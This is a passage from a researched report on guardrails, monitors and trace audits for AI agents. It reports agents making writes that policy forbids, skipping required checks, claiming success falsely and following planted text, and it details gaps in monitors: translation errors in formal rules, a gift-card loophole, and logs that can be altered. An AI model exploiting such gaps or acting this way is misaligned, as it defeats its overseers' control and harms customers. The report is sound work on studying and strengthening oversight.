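write(f): σ(f) becomes σ(f) ⊔ T

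copy(f, g): σ(g) becomes σ(f)

Copying a file does not change T, because the content does not pass through the model. So an agent can copy a sensitive file without tainting everything it does afterwards.

In Sistla and colleagues' example, an agent may upload a file to an outside site only if the file is labeled Public. The agent may read a company's server inventory, which is labeled Sensitive, but must not upload it. It may upload a status report, which starts with the label Public.

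| Step | Inferred action | Label of the report before | Verdict | Label of the report after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | upload the report | Public | allow | Public |
| 2 | copy the inventory over the report | Public | allow | Sensitive |
| 3 | upload the report | Sensitive | deny | Sensitive |

The commands in steps 1 and 3 are identical, and only the report's label has changed. The result is the same if the agent first copies the inventory to a temporary file and from there to the report, because the label is copied each time. The agent can still send out an unrelated public file. The full policy also takes T into account, so the agent couldn't evade the rule by reading the inventory and typing it into a request.

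System calls show which files a program opened but not what it did with their contents. If a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether counts this as a data flow from the first to the second, even if the script wrote only the date. The inferred flows therefore include the real ones and some that never happened, which is called over-approximation. Searching every file in a folder for a word has the same effect, because the search also opens any secret files there.

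Sistla and colleagues tested Tether by replaying recorded runs from two benchmarks of software and system administration work. Tether blocked all 344 harmful runs within its scope. It also blocked 5 of 218 harmless runs (2.3 per cent) on MonitoringBenchHonest and 69 of 1,372 (5.0 per cent) on LinuxArena. Over-approximation explains only 17 of these 74 false alarms, in which the agent had read sensitive files, often through broad searches. In the other 57, Tether identified the action correctly, but the policy was stricter than the work required. The agent had edited a protected file that its task didn't mention in 50 of these cases, and had contacted a site that the task didn't list in 7.

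The scope covers runs in which every action ran in the foreground, where Tether could trace it, and was of a kind that Tether models. It excludes background processes and database queries, which a stricter policy can block but Tether cannot follow in detail. Sistla and colleagues also refined their policy by testing drafts on benchmark runs, so new tasks might produce more errors. The runs were recordings, so no agent could respond to a block.

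Even with a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, Tether would block about 50 harmless runs for each harmful one if one run in a thousand were harmful. Sistla and colleagues suggest that Tether could ask the user about some of these runs instead of blocking them, but a user who answers 50 such questions for every real problem may stop reading them.

### What the two systems trust

FORGE's guarantee requires complete interception, as in Ferrando's theorem, and an accurate record of events, dependencies and identities. A tool that opens its own network connection by a route FORGE doesn't watch breaks the first condition. A tool that starts several tasks at once can break the second if one of them sends a message before FORGE has recorded it. FORGE also depends on someone correctly labelling untrusted sources and sensitive files, so it treats a confidential file that nobody labelled as an ordinary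 one.

Tether depends on its labels in the same way. Its trusted base also includes the operating system's kernel, the tracing of system calls, the disposable layer, the network proxy, the program that infers abstract actions, and Lean, the language in which Sistla and colleagues wrote the monitor and its proofs. They proved seven properties of their test policy for runs of any length. One is that Secret data never enters the agent's context if none is there at the start. But the proofs are about abstract actions, so they hold for the real computer only if Tether infers those actions correctly. To test this, Sistla and colleagues generated file operations whose data flow they knew, carried them out with randomly chosen commands and compared the labels. They fixed the gaps in the tracing that this and a further round of adversarial testing exposed, but such tests can't rule out other errors.

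Some harmful actions break no data-flow rule. For example, an agent can insert a fault into a program it has permission to edit without moving a secret or contacting an outsider. By Sistla and colleagues' count, 28.2 per cent of the MonitoringBenchHonest runs and 22.1 per cent of the LinuxArena runs can be judged only by examining content. In AgentDojo's travel tasks, the agent sometimes recommended a hotel because planted text had told it to. FORGE didn't check the recommendation because it was part of the agent's final answer, not a tool call. Neither system can rule out that somebody learns a secret from whether the agent acts at all, because each observes only one run at a time.

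Provenance can also be too coarse even when the monitor observes everything. In another of Palumbo and colleagues' examples, a manager asks a personal assistant whether Alex is free this week. The assistant may say that Alex is unavailable on Tuesday, but not that Alex is at the doctor's. Both answers draw on the same private conversations and go to the same person, so their graphs and labels are identical. FORGE handles this with a rule that uses a language model to check whether the answer gives reasons. In the example, it rejected an answer that mentioned medical appointments, then accepted one that gave only times. Palumbo and colleagues concede that this check is probabilistic and that a single miss is a breach of privacy.

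FORGE has to turn such a judgement into a yes or no before its rules can use it. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) compiles a run into a similar graph of facts and rules but keeps the uncertainty by giving each starting fact a probability. Suppose an email breaks a rule if a document is untrusted and a file is sensitive, and a classifier is 90 per cent sure of the first and 50 per cent sure of the second. If the two are independent, the probability of a violation is 45 per cent. If their relationship is unknown, the probability is between 40 and 50 per cent. The operator still has to choose how high it must be before the monitor blocks the email.

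## How are written policies turned into formal rules, and how faithful are they?

A guard enforces whatever formal rule it receives, so a mistake in translating the written policy affects every decision based on that rule. Kamath and colleagues print both versions of one rule from the shop in *τ-bench*. The written policy says that the refund for returned goods must go to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. Agent-C's formal rule for the return tool comes down to

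same(o, p) ∨ contains(p, "gift_card")

where o is the order and p is the ID of the payment method that will receive the refund. The first part is true if p matches the payment method recorded for the order. The second is true if the characters "gift_card" appear anywhere in p. Kamath and colleagues call this a faithful translation, but the second part doesn't check that the card exists.

| Where the refund would go | Written policy | Formal rule |
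| --- | --- | --- |
| the credit card that paid for the order | allowed | allowed |
| a PayPal account that did not pay for the order | forbidden | blocked |
| a gift card in the customer's account | allowed | allowed |
| an invented ID such as gift_card_0000000 | forbidden | allowed |
| a stranger's gift card | unclear | allowed |

The last case is unclear because the policy says "existing" but not whose card it must be. In their description of the rule, Kamath and colleagues add that the card must be in the user's account, which would forbid this refund.

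Agent-C's rules tie an order to the customer the agent has identified, but they don't establish who owns the gift card. Another rule could close this gap with an existing check, payment_method_works, which is true only if the order's owner has the payment method and can use it. However, the instructions that Kamath and colleagues wrote for a model that generates rules reserve this check for two other tools, one that changes the items in a pending order and one that exchanges delivered goods. Alternatively, the return tool could look up the card and reject it. The shop would then lose no money, but the protection would come from the tool's code, which would have to be part of the trusted base.

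Agent-C's perfect conformance score couldn't have revealed the gap, because it measures only whether the agent obeyed the formal rules. The hostile test customers didn't reveal it either. Those who try to divert a refund all ask for it to go to PayPal, which the rule blocks. Two others name a gift card that isn't in their account, but they want to use it to pay for a pending order, which a different tool handles.

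### From documents to Cedar rules

Writing formal rules by hand takes time and expertise, so some developers use autoformalization, in which a language model translates natural-language rules into formal ones. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) describes a five-step pipeline that produces rules in the authorization language Cedar.

1. A program reads the definitions of the agent's tools and generates a schema, which lists the actions that rules may mention and the fields and data types that belong to each.
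2. A language model, Gemini 3 Pro, receives the schema, the agent's instructions, the tool definitions and the policy documents, and drafts a set of rules.
3. A "hard critic" made of ordinary software checks the draft's syntax, compares it with the schema, and looks for rules that conflict or have no effect. It returns any errors to the model, which can retry up to three times.
4. A "soft critic", made of two calls to the smaller model Gemini 2.5 Flash, judges whether the rules match the meaning of the documents.
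5. Cedar's engine, which runs outside the agent, applies the finished rules to each tool call. If the engine fails, the call doesn't run.

Mondl and colleagues describe the output as "formally verified policies", but only the third step involves formal verification. It can show that the rules are well formed, refer to real tools and don't cancel each other out. Only the soft critic compares the rules' meaning with the policy, and its verdict is a model's judgement, not a proof. A Cedar version of the gift-card rule would pass the hard critic, because a payment ID is text and Cedar rules can search text for a pattern.

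Cedar judges each request separately, so a helper program examines the earlier conversation and adds what it finds to each request as yes-or-no fields, such as whether the user has confirmed a new entry. Part of the policy is therefore translated in the helper program's code, which someone reading only the Cedar rules won't see.

### Coverage on MedAgentBench

Mondl and colleagues tested their rules by replaying recorded runs from MedAgentBench, a benchmark in which agents read and write electronic medical records. The benchmark has no safety policy of its own. In *Symbolic Guardrails for Domain-Specific Agents* (2026), Hong and colleagues had created one with 88 rules, using GPT-5.2 to draft it and a hazard analysis to extend it. They had then coded guards by hand for 23 of the rules.

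Mondl and colleagues claim to cover substantially more of this policy but don't say how many of the 88 rules they cover. A rough count is possible from their published rule files, which contain 39 prohibitions, each labelled with its source. Nineteen come from the written policy and cite 17 of its 56 points (the total given in the files). The other 20 come from the program code of Hong and colleagues' tools, which Claude Opus 4.7 transcribed separately. Seventeen of 56 points is 30 per cent, while 23 of 88 rules is 26 per cent. These percentages aren't strictly comparable, because one point can contain several rules, but they give little support to the claim of substantially more coverage.

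Four of the policy's eight sections have no formal rules. These sections cover matters such as how the agent presents itself and frames clinical reasoning, and checking them would require a program that judges the agent's prose. The files leave out five points on privacy for the same reason.

The main results show two different measures side by side. Hong and colleagues' figure is the share of runs that broke one of their 23 rules, and the Cedar figure is the share in which Cedar blocked at least one call.

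| Tasks | Agent's tools | Runs that broke the 23 rules | Runs blocked by Cedar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ordinary | raw web requests | 39.0% | 30.3% |
| ordinary | typed tools | 23.0% | 57.7% |
| ordinary | typed tools with Hong's guards | 0% | 55.7% |
| adversarial | raw web requests | 78.0% | 72.0% |
| adversarial | typed tools | 62.0% | 82.0% |
| adversarial | typed tools with Hong's guards | 0% | 85.7% |

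Cedar's rate is lower in both rows with raw web requests, although Mondl and colleagues write that it is consistently higher because Cedar's rules cover more of the policy.

A high block rate is weak evidence of a faithful translation, since a rule that forbade everything would score 100 per cent. On the ordinary tasks, Cedar blocked 253 of the 259 runs in which the agent tried to write to a record. The two prohibitions that fired most often, 416 times each, both require the user's confirmation before a write and test the same field. In a live system, the agent could ask for confirmation and continue, but these runs were recorded, so the agent couldn't respond to a block. Cedar also blocked 82 of the ordinary runs with Hong's guards in which the agent never tried to write anything, although according to the paper such runs cannot be blocked.

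The experiment measured enforcement but did not test whether doctors could still do their work. Mondl and colleagues warn that developers may switch off a guard whose rules are too narrow.

### Four kinds of translation error

The first kind is an omitted exception. The medical policy forbids backdating an entry unless the user explicitly asks for it, and the Cedar rule based on that sentence keeps the exception. But a rule taken from the tool code requires a new observation's issue time to be within an hour of the present, with no exception. Because one prohibition is enough to block a call, a doctor who explicitly tells the agent to give a result yesterday's issue date will get a refusal that the written policy doesn't support.

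The rule on duplicates has a similar fault. The policy tells the agent to check whether the user intends a repeated entry, but the Cedar rule blocks every repeat. If a nurse records the same temperature for a patient twice in one session, the second entry fails even if she confirms that she took two readings. According to a comment in the files, another rule blocked urgent orders even when the user had asked for urgency, until a later version corrected it.

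A rule has the wrong scope if it applies to more or fewer cases than the sentence it translates, as the gift-card rule does. Kamath and colleagues give another example, from an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote Agent-C's rules. The handwritten rule lets the agent read a customer's profile only after a lookup has returned that customer's ID. Sonnet's rule requires a successful lookup but doesn't compare the IDs. It would let the agent read Ethan Thomas's profile to Sophia Hernandez once she had identified herself.

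Sonnet's rule also names six actions, such as cancelling an order, that require an earlier look at the customer's profile. It joins the six requirements with "or", so meeting any one of them is enough, and an agent that never cancels an order meets the cancellation requirement automatically. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) classifies errors in translating logic problems. It lists the wrong connective as a standard type, drawing on an earlier analysis of 604,000 faulty translations by students. It adds omission, fabrication and contradiction as errors that arise when a model translates several statements together, as it must with a policy.

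Kamath and colleagues describe both versions of the profile rule as correct. The agent Qwen3-8B scored the same on the ordinary shop tasks with Sonnet's rules as with the handwritten ones. Honest customers have little reason to ask for somebody else's profile, so equal scores on their tasks don't show that the two sets of rules are equivalent.

Undefined terms cause a third kind of error. The medical policy requires the agent to retrieve only what it needs. The Cedar rule forbids requests for more than 50 records, a number that comes from neither the policy nor the tool code. The rule lets an agent that needs one blood test request 50, and it prevents an agent that needs 60 from getting them in one request. The shop's phrase "original payment method" is also unclear. Agent-C compares the refund with the last payment method on the order, but customers may change the method while an order is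 pending, and the policy doesn't define which method is then the original.

Finally, a rule may depend on a fact that the monitor can't observe. For example, the user must confirm that they have reviewed the patient's allergies before the agent enters a prescription. The helper program searches the user's messages for a pattern of words such as "allergy", "reviewed" and "none", and sets a field to "true" if it finds one. The message "I haven't reviewed her allergies" might therefore count as a confirmation. Even a perfect reading would establish only that the user claims to have done the review. Neither problem is visible in the Cedar rule, which only requires the field to be true.

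### Which checks can reveal an omitted exception?

Most of the methods developers can use to check a set of rules will miss an omitted exception unless somebody already has it in mind.

| Check | What it finds | Can it reveal an omitted exception? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| syntax and types | malformed rules, unknown tools and fields | no |
| contradictions and unreachable rules | rules that conflict or can never apply | only if the omission causes such a fault |
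| stated invariants | cases in which the rules break a stated property | only if a property covers the exception |
| test cases | wrong decisions in the chosen cases | only if a case uses the exception |
| clause-by-clause human review | clauses that the rules omit or distort | yes, if the reviewer starts from the policy |

Syntax and type checks help because models sometimes invent the things a rule refers to. *Prose2Policy (P2P)* (2026), which describes a pipeline for another policy language, cites earlier studies in which models made up entities and attributes. A schema check catches a made-up tool, but not a made-up limit of 50 records, because 50 is a valid number. The wording of the error message also affects how well a model repairs its draft. In one test reported in *Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026), a model fixed a syntax error on the first request in 5 of 10 runs when the message was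 only that a semicolon was expected, and in all 10 when the message included the fix.

Software is also better than a model at finding contradictions and unreachable rules. *Hybrid AI Patterns* reports that static checks, which analyse rules without running them, found every structural fault the researchers had planted. When a model reviewed sets of 64 rules, it found an unreachable rule in only two or three sets out of 10.

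But rules can defeat a policy's purpose without contradicting each other. One medical rule forbids giving an order the priority "stat" (immediately) unless the user has asked for urgency. Another, taken from the tool code, forbids every priority except "stat". An agent placing a routine order can satisfy both only by leaving the priority blank. A contradiction check would accept both rules, since blank and urgent orders can still satisfy them. The second rule fired 280 times in the replayed runs.

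An invariant is a property that the rules should have for every possible request. For refunds, somebody could state that money never goes to a payment method outside the account of the order's owner. An SMT solver can then look for an order o and a payment ID p that satisfy

(same(o, p) ∨ contains(p, "gift_card")) ∧ p ∉ account(o)

and would find one at once, such as p = "gift_card_0". This would have exposed the gap in Agent-C's rule. But the invariant only says that something bad never happens, and a rule that blocks too much satisfies every invariant of this form. To reveal the missing exception for backdating, somebody would have to state the opposite kind of property, that a user who explicitly asks for an earlier date can get one. Whoever states it must already have noticed the exception in the policy.

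Test cases have the same limitation. In another experiment in *Hybrid AI Patterns*, a model turned a single policy sentence into a formal rule five times. All five rules eventually passed six hidden test cases, and three rules passed at the first attempt. Six cases may be enough for one sentence, but a long policy has many exceptions, and each needs its own case. The expected answers must also come from the policy. If the model that wrote the rule also writes the tests, it may repeat the same misreading in both.

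Some developers try to automate the check that a formal rule means the same as the original sentence. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) tests back-translation, in which a model puts each formal rule back into words and compares the result with the original. The researchers inserted 120 scope errors, for example by writing "patient record" where the sentence mentioned only a patient's ID. The model found 109 of them (90.8 per cent) and wrongly flagged 2.3 per cent of 610 correct rules.

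The researchers then checked real output, 1,148 rules extracted from 714 sentences. In the most common error, the extraction turned a permission or duty into a record that one thing belonged to another, so the model had no rule to compare with the sentence. A separate mechanical check flagged 11 sentences for this fault, and 10 of them contained errors.

Back-translation starts from the rules, so it can miss a policy clause that has no rule. A human reviewer can go through the policy sentence by sentence and look for the rule that covers each condition and each "unless". The labels in Mondl and colleagues' files make this easier, since any point of the policy without a label has no rule. When He and colleagues audited Soteria's rules by hand, they corrected some and added others. For the medical rules, the reviewer would also have to read the helper program, because it contains the faulty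 allergy check.

The studies from 2026 don't show how often a model drops an exception from a whole organisational policy. The 90.8 per cent figure applies to errors that researchers inserted deliberately, and Kamath and colleagues compared generated rules with handwritten ones mainly through task scores. According to *Prose2Policy (P2P)*, earlier studies mostly reported limited accuracy, particularly for complex policies and those with several clauses, which are most likely to contain exceptions. Until somebody directly measures how often models drop exceptions, an organisation has good reason to treat generated rules as a draft.

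### Leaving the interpretation to a model

Two systems from 2025, GuardAgent and ShieldAgent, have a model do more of the interpretation while the agent is running. In GuardAgent, a model reads the safety requirements and the agent's proposed action, plans a check, and writes code to carry it out. ShieldAgent extracts rules from policy documents before the run, much as the Cedar pipeline does. While the agent is running, a model selects the rules relevant to each action and plans how to check them, and the system combines the results into a probabilistic judgement.

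Checks are more flexible when a model interprets the written policy as the agent acts. The model could read a doctor's question and judge how many records it requires, which would be closer to the policy's meaning than a fixed limit of 50. It could also apply parts of the policy that the Cedar files leave out because no simple test expresses them. But the model may interpret the same sentence differently in two similar cases, and text in the conversation may mislead it. Nobody can review the model's interpretation in advance, because the model produces it only when the agent acts.

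DynaGuard, which also relies on a model's reading of the policy, conformed less often than Agent-C in Kamath and colleagues' tests. The comparison favours Agent-C because the tests measured conformance against the formal rules. If DynaGuard had correctly refused a refund to an invented gift card and Agent-C had allowed it, the difference would not have affected either score.

Fixed rules make the same mistake every time. A thief who finds the gift-card gap can use it until the shop notices, but the shop can then close it with one correction and test that it works. Fixed rules are therefore better where a policy depends on recorded facts, such as who owns a payment method. For a phrase like "only what's needed", a model's judgement may be closer to the policy than any fixed number, and the hospital could have a person decide cases where the model's confidence is low.

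## Can a finished run be judged from its trace?

After a run, an organisation can examine the trace for errors that no guard blocked. It can check whether the final records are correct, whether the agent was allowed to take each step, and whether the conversation looks acceptable to a reader. A run can pass one of these tests and fail another.

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) describes a customer who asks the airline's agent in *τ²-Bench* to cancel a reservation. The policy forbids the cancellation, but the agent cancels anyway and the conversation ends politely. The benchmark fails the run because a booking that should still be active is cancelled in the final database, but an LLM judge that reads the transcript passes it. The table compares this run with two other possible runs.

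| Run | Final records | Tool calls | Conversation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The agent politely cancels a booking that the policy protects | wrong | forbidden | looks fine |
| The agent cancels an eligible booking without looking it up | right | a required check is missing | looks fine |
| The agent politely refuses to cancel an eligible booking | wrong | permitted | looks fine |

### Four scores for 2,160 runs

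Im measured how often such verdicts differ. Two models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, worked through 50 airline and 40 shop tasks from *τ²-Bench*, three times under each of four set-ups, which makes 2,160 runs. Im scored every run in four ways:

- **Final-state scoring**, the benchmark's own method, compares the final database and the agent's actions with a reference answer for the task.
- **An LLM judge**, GPT-4.1-mini, reads the conversation and the tool calls, without the policy or the reference answer.
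- **The same judge with the policy** also receives the airline's or shop's full rules.
- **A write check**, which Im calls the boundary evaluator, compares two facts: whether the task called for a write (a call that changes the database) and whether the trace contains a successful one. It fails a run if the agent made a write when none was due, or made none when one was.

The judge scored each run twice and gave the same verdict 98.2 per cent of the time, but it agreed with final-state scoring on only 56.2 per cent of runs. Getting the same verdict twice therefore does not show that the verdict is right. The judge passed 929 of the 1,007 runs that final-state scoring failed, and failed only 17 of the runs that final-state scoring passed.

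### Comparison with human labels

To find out which verdicts were correct, Im and a colleague at the same company labelled 120 of the runs without seeing the evaluators' verdicts or the reference answers. For each run, they decided whether the agent handled the request correctly, whether it complied with the policy, and whether it was right to make or withhold a write. They worked separately, then met to settle their disagreements on 62 of the runs.

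Im also gave the labelled runs to stronger judges. The table shows how often each evaluator agreed with the human labels, weighted to represent all 2,160 runs. It also shows how the evaluators judged 11 runs in which the labels confirmed a forbidden write and 55 runs labelled correct in all three respects.

| Evaluator | Agreement on the request | Agreement on the write decision | Forbidden writes passed (of 11) | Correct runs failed (of 55) |
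| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 60.4% | 58.1% | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini with policy | 61.5% | 59.8% | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.7% | 67.3% | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 58.0% | 55.7% | 0 | 40 |
| write check | 76.6% | 70.8% | 0 | 2 |
| final-state scoring | 81.8% | 75.8% | 0 | 9 |

The judges in this table read full transcripts. In the main experiment, GPT-4.1-mini read shortened transcripts and passed all 11 forbidden writes, with or without the policy, so missing text was not the main problem. The policy didn't make GPT-4.1-mini stricter, and it made the stronger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, fail most of the correct runs. A service could still use GPT-5.6 Sol to select runs for human review, but its staff would have to read many correct ones.

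The write check caught all 11 forbidden writes because of how they were defined. Im counted a run among the 11 if the human labels said the write decision was wrong and the benchmark had expected no write, and the second condition is the write check's own test. Its results on all 53 runs with a wrong write decision are more informative. It caught 24 of these: the 11 forbidden writes and 13 runs in which the agent never made a write that was due. In 25 of the 29 it missed, the agent made a write when one was due but got its content or timing wrong. The check can't detect a change to the wrong item, for example. It agreed with the human labels slightly more than GPT-5.6 Sol did without the policy, but the difference could be due to chance.

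Policy compliance was the hardest of the three questions, even for people. The two annotators at first agreed on it in 65 per cent of runs. After deciding to judge compliance by how things stood at the end of the conversation, they relabelled the runs and agreed in 74 per cent. Calling every run compliant would match the final labels 68.8 per cent of the time, and none of the four original evaluators did as well.

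*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) also found that LLM judges do badly on *τ²-Bench* runs where the agent claims to have finished but the final state is wrong. According to Im, that study covered 9,876 runs, and its judges scored at most 0.65 at telling failed runs from successful ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

### How would a service know whether a write was due?

The write check gets half its input from the benchmark, which lists the correct actions for each task. If the list contains no write, the task doesn't require one. An airline has no such list for future customers. Im suggests that a service could specify, for each type of request, whether a write should follow. This is too coarse for cancellations, because the right response to the same request depends on the booking.

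The airline could instead work out the answer for each request from its policy and records. For a reservation r at time t, let D be the records just before t. Then

due(r, t) = asked(r, t) ∧ eligible(r, D)

A cancellation is due if the customer has asked for it and the records show that the booking qualifies. Suppose a customer asks at 15:00 on 15 May to cancel an uninsured economy booking made at 9:00 the day before, and the airline has not cancelled any of the flights in the booking. The booking is 30 hours old and none of the four grounds applies, so no cancellation is due. If the trace contains a successful call to cancel_reservation, the agent made a forbidden write, and the airline can detect it without a reference answer.

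Forbidden writes are easier to find than required writes that the agent didn't make. If a booking isn't eligible for cancellation, cancelling it is wrong whatever the customer said, so the airline can find the error from its records alone. To find a cancellation that the agent should have made but didn't, the airline also has to know what the customer asked for. Unless the customer makes the request through a form, a model would have to interpret the conversation.

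*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) gives some evidence on how well a program can decide eligibility. The researchers wrote small programs that read the airline's database before each write and block the write if it breaks a rule. The cancellation program blocked 161 calls, and none of them was in the reference answers. But the program for checked bags blocked 42 updates, and 40 of them were in the reference answers. The same team wrote both programs from the same policy, so a service would have to test each rule it derives before relying on it.

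Some rules depend on facts that are in neither the conversation nor the trace. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes requests that look normal to the agent but break a company's policy because of who the recipient is or what a document is for. An auditor has to get such facts from the company's other records. If no record contains the fact, such as whether a passenger is really ill, the audit depends on the passenger having told the truth, just as the guard did.

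### Why Im's gates made little difference

Im used four set-ups to test whether a check before each write would prevent forbidden writes. With no check, the agents made a forbidden write in 60 of 540 runs (11.1 per cent). These were 58 of the 300 airline runs and 2 of the 240 shop runs.

In the other set-ups, a verifier (GPT-4.1-mini with the policy) read a digest of the conversation before each write and accepted or rejected the call. One set-up recorded rejections but let the writes go ahead. Another let the agent revise a rejected call up to twice, but the last version went ahead even if the verifier rejected it. Only the strictest set-up blocked the write and handed the case to a human.

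Even the strictest set-up did not significantly reduce forbidden writes. Im matched each run without gates to one under this set-up. For GPT-4.1 on the airline tasks, nine pairs had a forbidden write only without the gates and nine only with them. For GPT-4.1-mini, the counts were 11 and 4, a difference that could be due to chance. For GPT-4.1 on the shop tasks, the gates may even have done harm: 17 runs passed the write check only without them and 4 only with them. This difference was not significant after Im corrected for the number of comparisons.

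Im traced two of the shop failures to the digest, which kept only the first 800 characters of each message and covered the latest 20 messages, or the latest 8 if the text was still too long. In one run, an order's status began at character 950 of a tool result. The verifier never received the status and rejected a valid change five times, mostly because it had no evidence that the order was still pending. In the other run, the digest left out the messages in which the customer had proved their identity. Shop tool results exceeded 800 characters more than twice as often as airline tool results.

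This explains how the gates blocked valid requests, but not why they let forbidden cancellations through. One likely reason is the verifier, since the same small model passed all 11 confirmed forbidden writes when it acted as a judge with the policy.

The monitors that did better, such as Agent-C and Soteria, apply fixed rules to recorded facts and block every call that breaks one, as do the programs that Reddy and colleagues wrote. On the airline tasks, Reddy's programs raised GPT-4o-mini's success rate from 29.6 to 42.0 per cent, and a repetition with three times as many runs gave almost the same gain. GPT-5.2's rate rose from 61.2 to 71.6 per cent in a single experiment. Similar programs did not help on the shop tasks, because the shop's tools already reject many forbidden calls. This may be one reason Im found so few forbidden writes there, although Im suggests that the shop has fewer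 tasks that require a refusal.

The studies also measure different things. Agent-C's and Soteria's perfect conformance scores cover only the rules those systems enforce, whereas Im used the benchmark's reference answers to count forbidden writes, a method that could also reveal a missing rule.

*If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) compared a model that reviews an agent's output with fixed rules applied to its tool calls. With the reviewer, 58.6 per cent of runs failed a mechanical check of the trace, while none failed under the fixed rules. The reviewer acted only after the tools had run and the agent had received the protected data, so it could change the answer but not undo the exposure.

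### Right result, missing check

Final-state scoring can pass a run in which the agent reached the right result by luck. Suppose a customer says they booked this morning, and the agent cancels without looking up the booking. If the customer is telling the truth, the database ends up as it should. *Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) calls this a near miss or latent failure and gives a method for finding it in finished runs.

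1. An earlier system, ToolGuard, turns the written policy into a program for each kind of write. The program for cancellations, for example, looks up the booking and calculates its age.
2. For each write in the trace, the detector runs the matching program with the arguments that the agent used.
3. Whenever the program needs to look something up, the detector searches the earlier part of the trace for that lookup, or for another that returned the same information.
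4. If it finds neither, it reports a near miss.

Rabinovich and colleagues ran six models four times on each of the 50 airline tasks. In 8 to 17 per cent of the runs that contained a write, the agent reached the right final state but skipped a required lookup. (Im reports this range as a share of calls, but it is a share of runs.) GPT-5-chat had the highest rate. Most often, the agent moved a passenger to a new flight without checking that the flight was available. The researchers had added a tool to the benchmark for this check.

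The detector also needs checking. One of the researchers labelled about 400 runs by hand and found near misses in 7 per cent. A search program written by Claude Sonnet 4 found exactly the same ones, but one written by GPT-5.1-Codex reported 17 per cent for one agent and 20 per cent for another, because it failed to detect lookups that were in the trace.

Other counts are higher. *PolicyGuide* (2026) found that, in successful runs, an unguarded agent skipped a required lookup before 25.4 per cent of individual writes in the airline and 47.6 per cent in the shop. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, report that 27 to 78 per cent of successes on the original *τ-bench* contain a violation, under a broader definition that includes false statements to the customer. Their judge was GPT-5, given the policy and the reference answer. Im found that a strong judge given the policy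 marked most of the correct runs as failures, so Cao and colleagues' figures may be too high.

A near miss breaks the policy if the policy requires the check itself, but not if it requires only the right outcome. Im's annotators judged compliance by the outcome, so they could have called many near misses compliant. An airline has reason to be stricter, because an agent that doesn't verify what customers say will also believe dishonest ones.

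*Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) describes runs that break a policy even though every step passes its own check. For instance, several refunds might each stay under a limit but exceed it in total. An auditor therefore has to apply some rules to the whole trace. *Willful Disobedience*, by Sharma, Barke and Zorn, describes AgentPex, a tool that extracts rules from an agent's instructions and uses them to evaluate finished traces.

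### What the trace must contain

An ordinary log of tool calls is not enough for these judgements. Cao and colleagues list four comparisons an auditor should be able to make: the agent's actions against the policy, its statements about the policy against the policy itself, its statements about data against what the tools returned, and the actions it claims against those it carried out. The trace must include the full text of messages and tool results, the arguments of every call, and the version of the policy in force at the time. It must also include the relevant records as they stood at each write, because a booking that was eligible then may look ineligible a few days later.

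The trace must also distinguish calls that ran from those that failed or that a guard blocked. The benchmark scores a run by repeating its calls on a fresh copy of the database, so Reddy and colleagues had to remove the blocked calls first. Otherwise, the scoring program might have carried out a cancellation that the guard had prevented. The trace should also record why each call was blocked. In the tests of LeanGuard by Sankar and colleagues, 72 of the 1,702 blocked calls on *τ²-Bench* were due to faults in the surrounding software rather than policy breaches.

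Some facts are credible only if someone other than the agent records them. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) gives an invented example in which a firm states that a person approves every external email its agent sends. To make the claim testable, the firm narrows it to emails with attachments sent in March, each of which needs prior approval naming the recipient and the attachment. An auditor compares the agent's log, the approvals held on a separate authorization server, and the mail gateway's list of deliveries.

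| Email | Agent's log | Authorization server | Mail gateway | Finding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| tx-19 | names an approval | holds a matching approval | delivered | complied |
| tx-23 | shows a confirmation in the chat | holds no approval | delivered | violated the policy |
| tx-31 | names no approval | log for that hour is lost | – | undecidable |

The violation is enough to contradict the firm's claim about March, provided the server's log is complete for the relevant period. To support the claim, the auditor would need evidence that the records cover every such email and that each email complied. If the auditor can neither contradict nor support the claim, Zhao and colleagues would have the auditor call it undecidable and name the missing record. The confirmation in the chat has the same weakness as Agent-C's action_confirmed tool, because the only evidence for it is a record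 on the agent's side.

### Protecting the trace

A trace has integrity if nobody has altered its entries, and it is complete if it contains every event that it should. The usual protection for integrity is a hash chain. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data that changes if the data change. In the version that *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes, the hash of entry n is

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, n, eₙ)

where eₙ is the content of the entry and H is the hash function. Suppose somebody changes entry 5 of a ten-entry log to hide a cancellation. Its hash no longer matches, and if they replace that hash, entry 6 no longer matches, and so on to the end. Yuan and colleagues use such a chain in AEGIS and also sign each entry.

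An administrator who controls the whole log can hide a change to an unsigned chain by recalculating every hash from entry 5 onwards. Deleting the last three entries is even easier because, as *BioFirewall* (2026) points out, the beginning of a valid chain is itself a valid chain. To detect either change, somebody outside the administrator's control has to keep a copy of the latest hash and the number of entries.

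None of this reveals an event that was never logged. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes one such system, states that completeness is not a goal. AEGIS can't record calls that bypass the software it monitors. Logs can also lose entries by accident. In tests reported in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026), a log silently lost 9.66 per cent of its records when two processes wrote to it at once, and 31.32 per cent when eight did.

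To detect missing events, the auditor needs a second record that the agent doesn't write and that covers every relevant action. For cancellations, the airline could use its own reservation system. If that system lists 40 cancellations by the agent on one day and the traces contain 39, one is missing from the traces, even if every hash is correct. This comparison works only if the system records which cancellations came from the agent. It can't reveal an action that is missing from both records.

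## How is a credential checked for one particular action?

In the audit Zhao and colleagues describe, an approval counted as evidence because a separate server held it. A shop that gets an order from a customer's agent usually can't access the customer's records, so the agent has to supply the evidence. It can use a verifiable credential, which is a statement about a subject that an issuer has signed and a third party can check.

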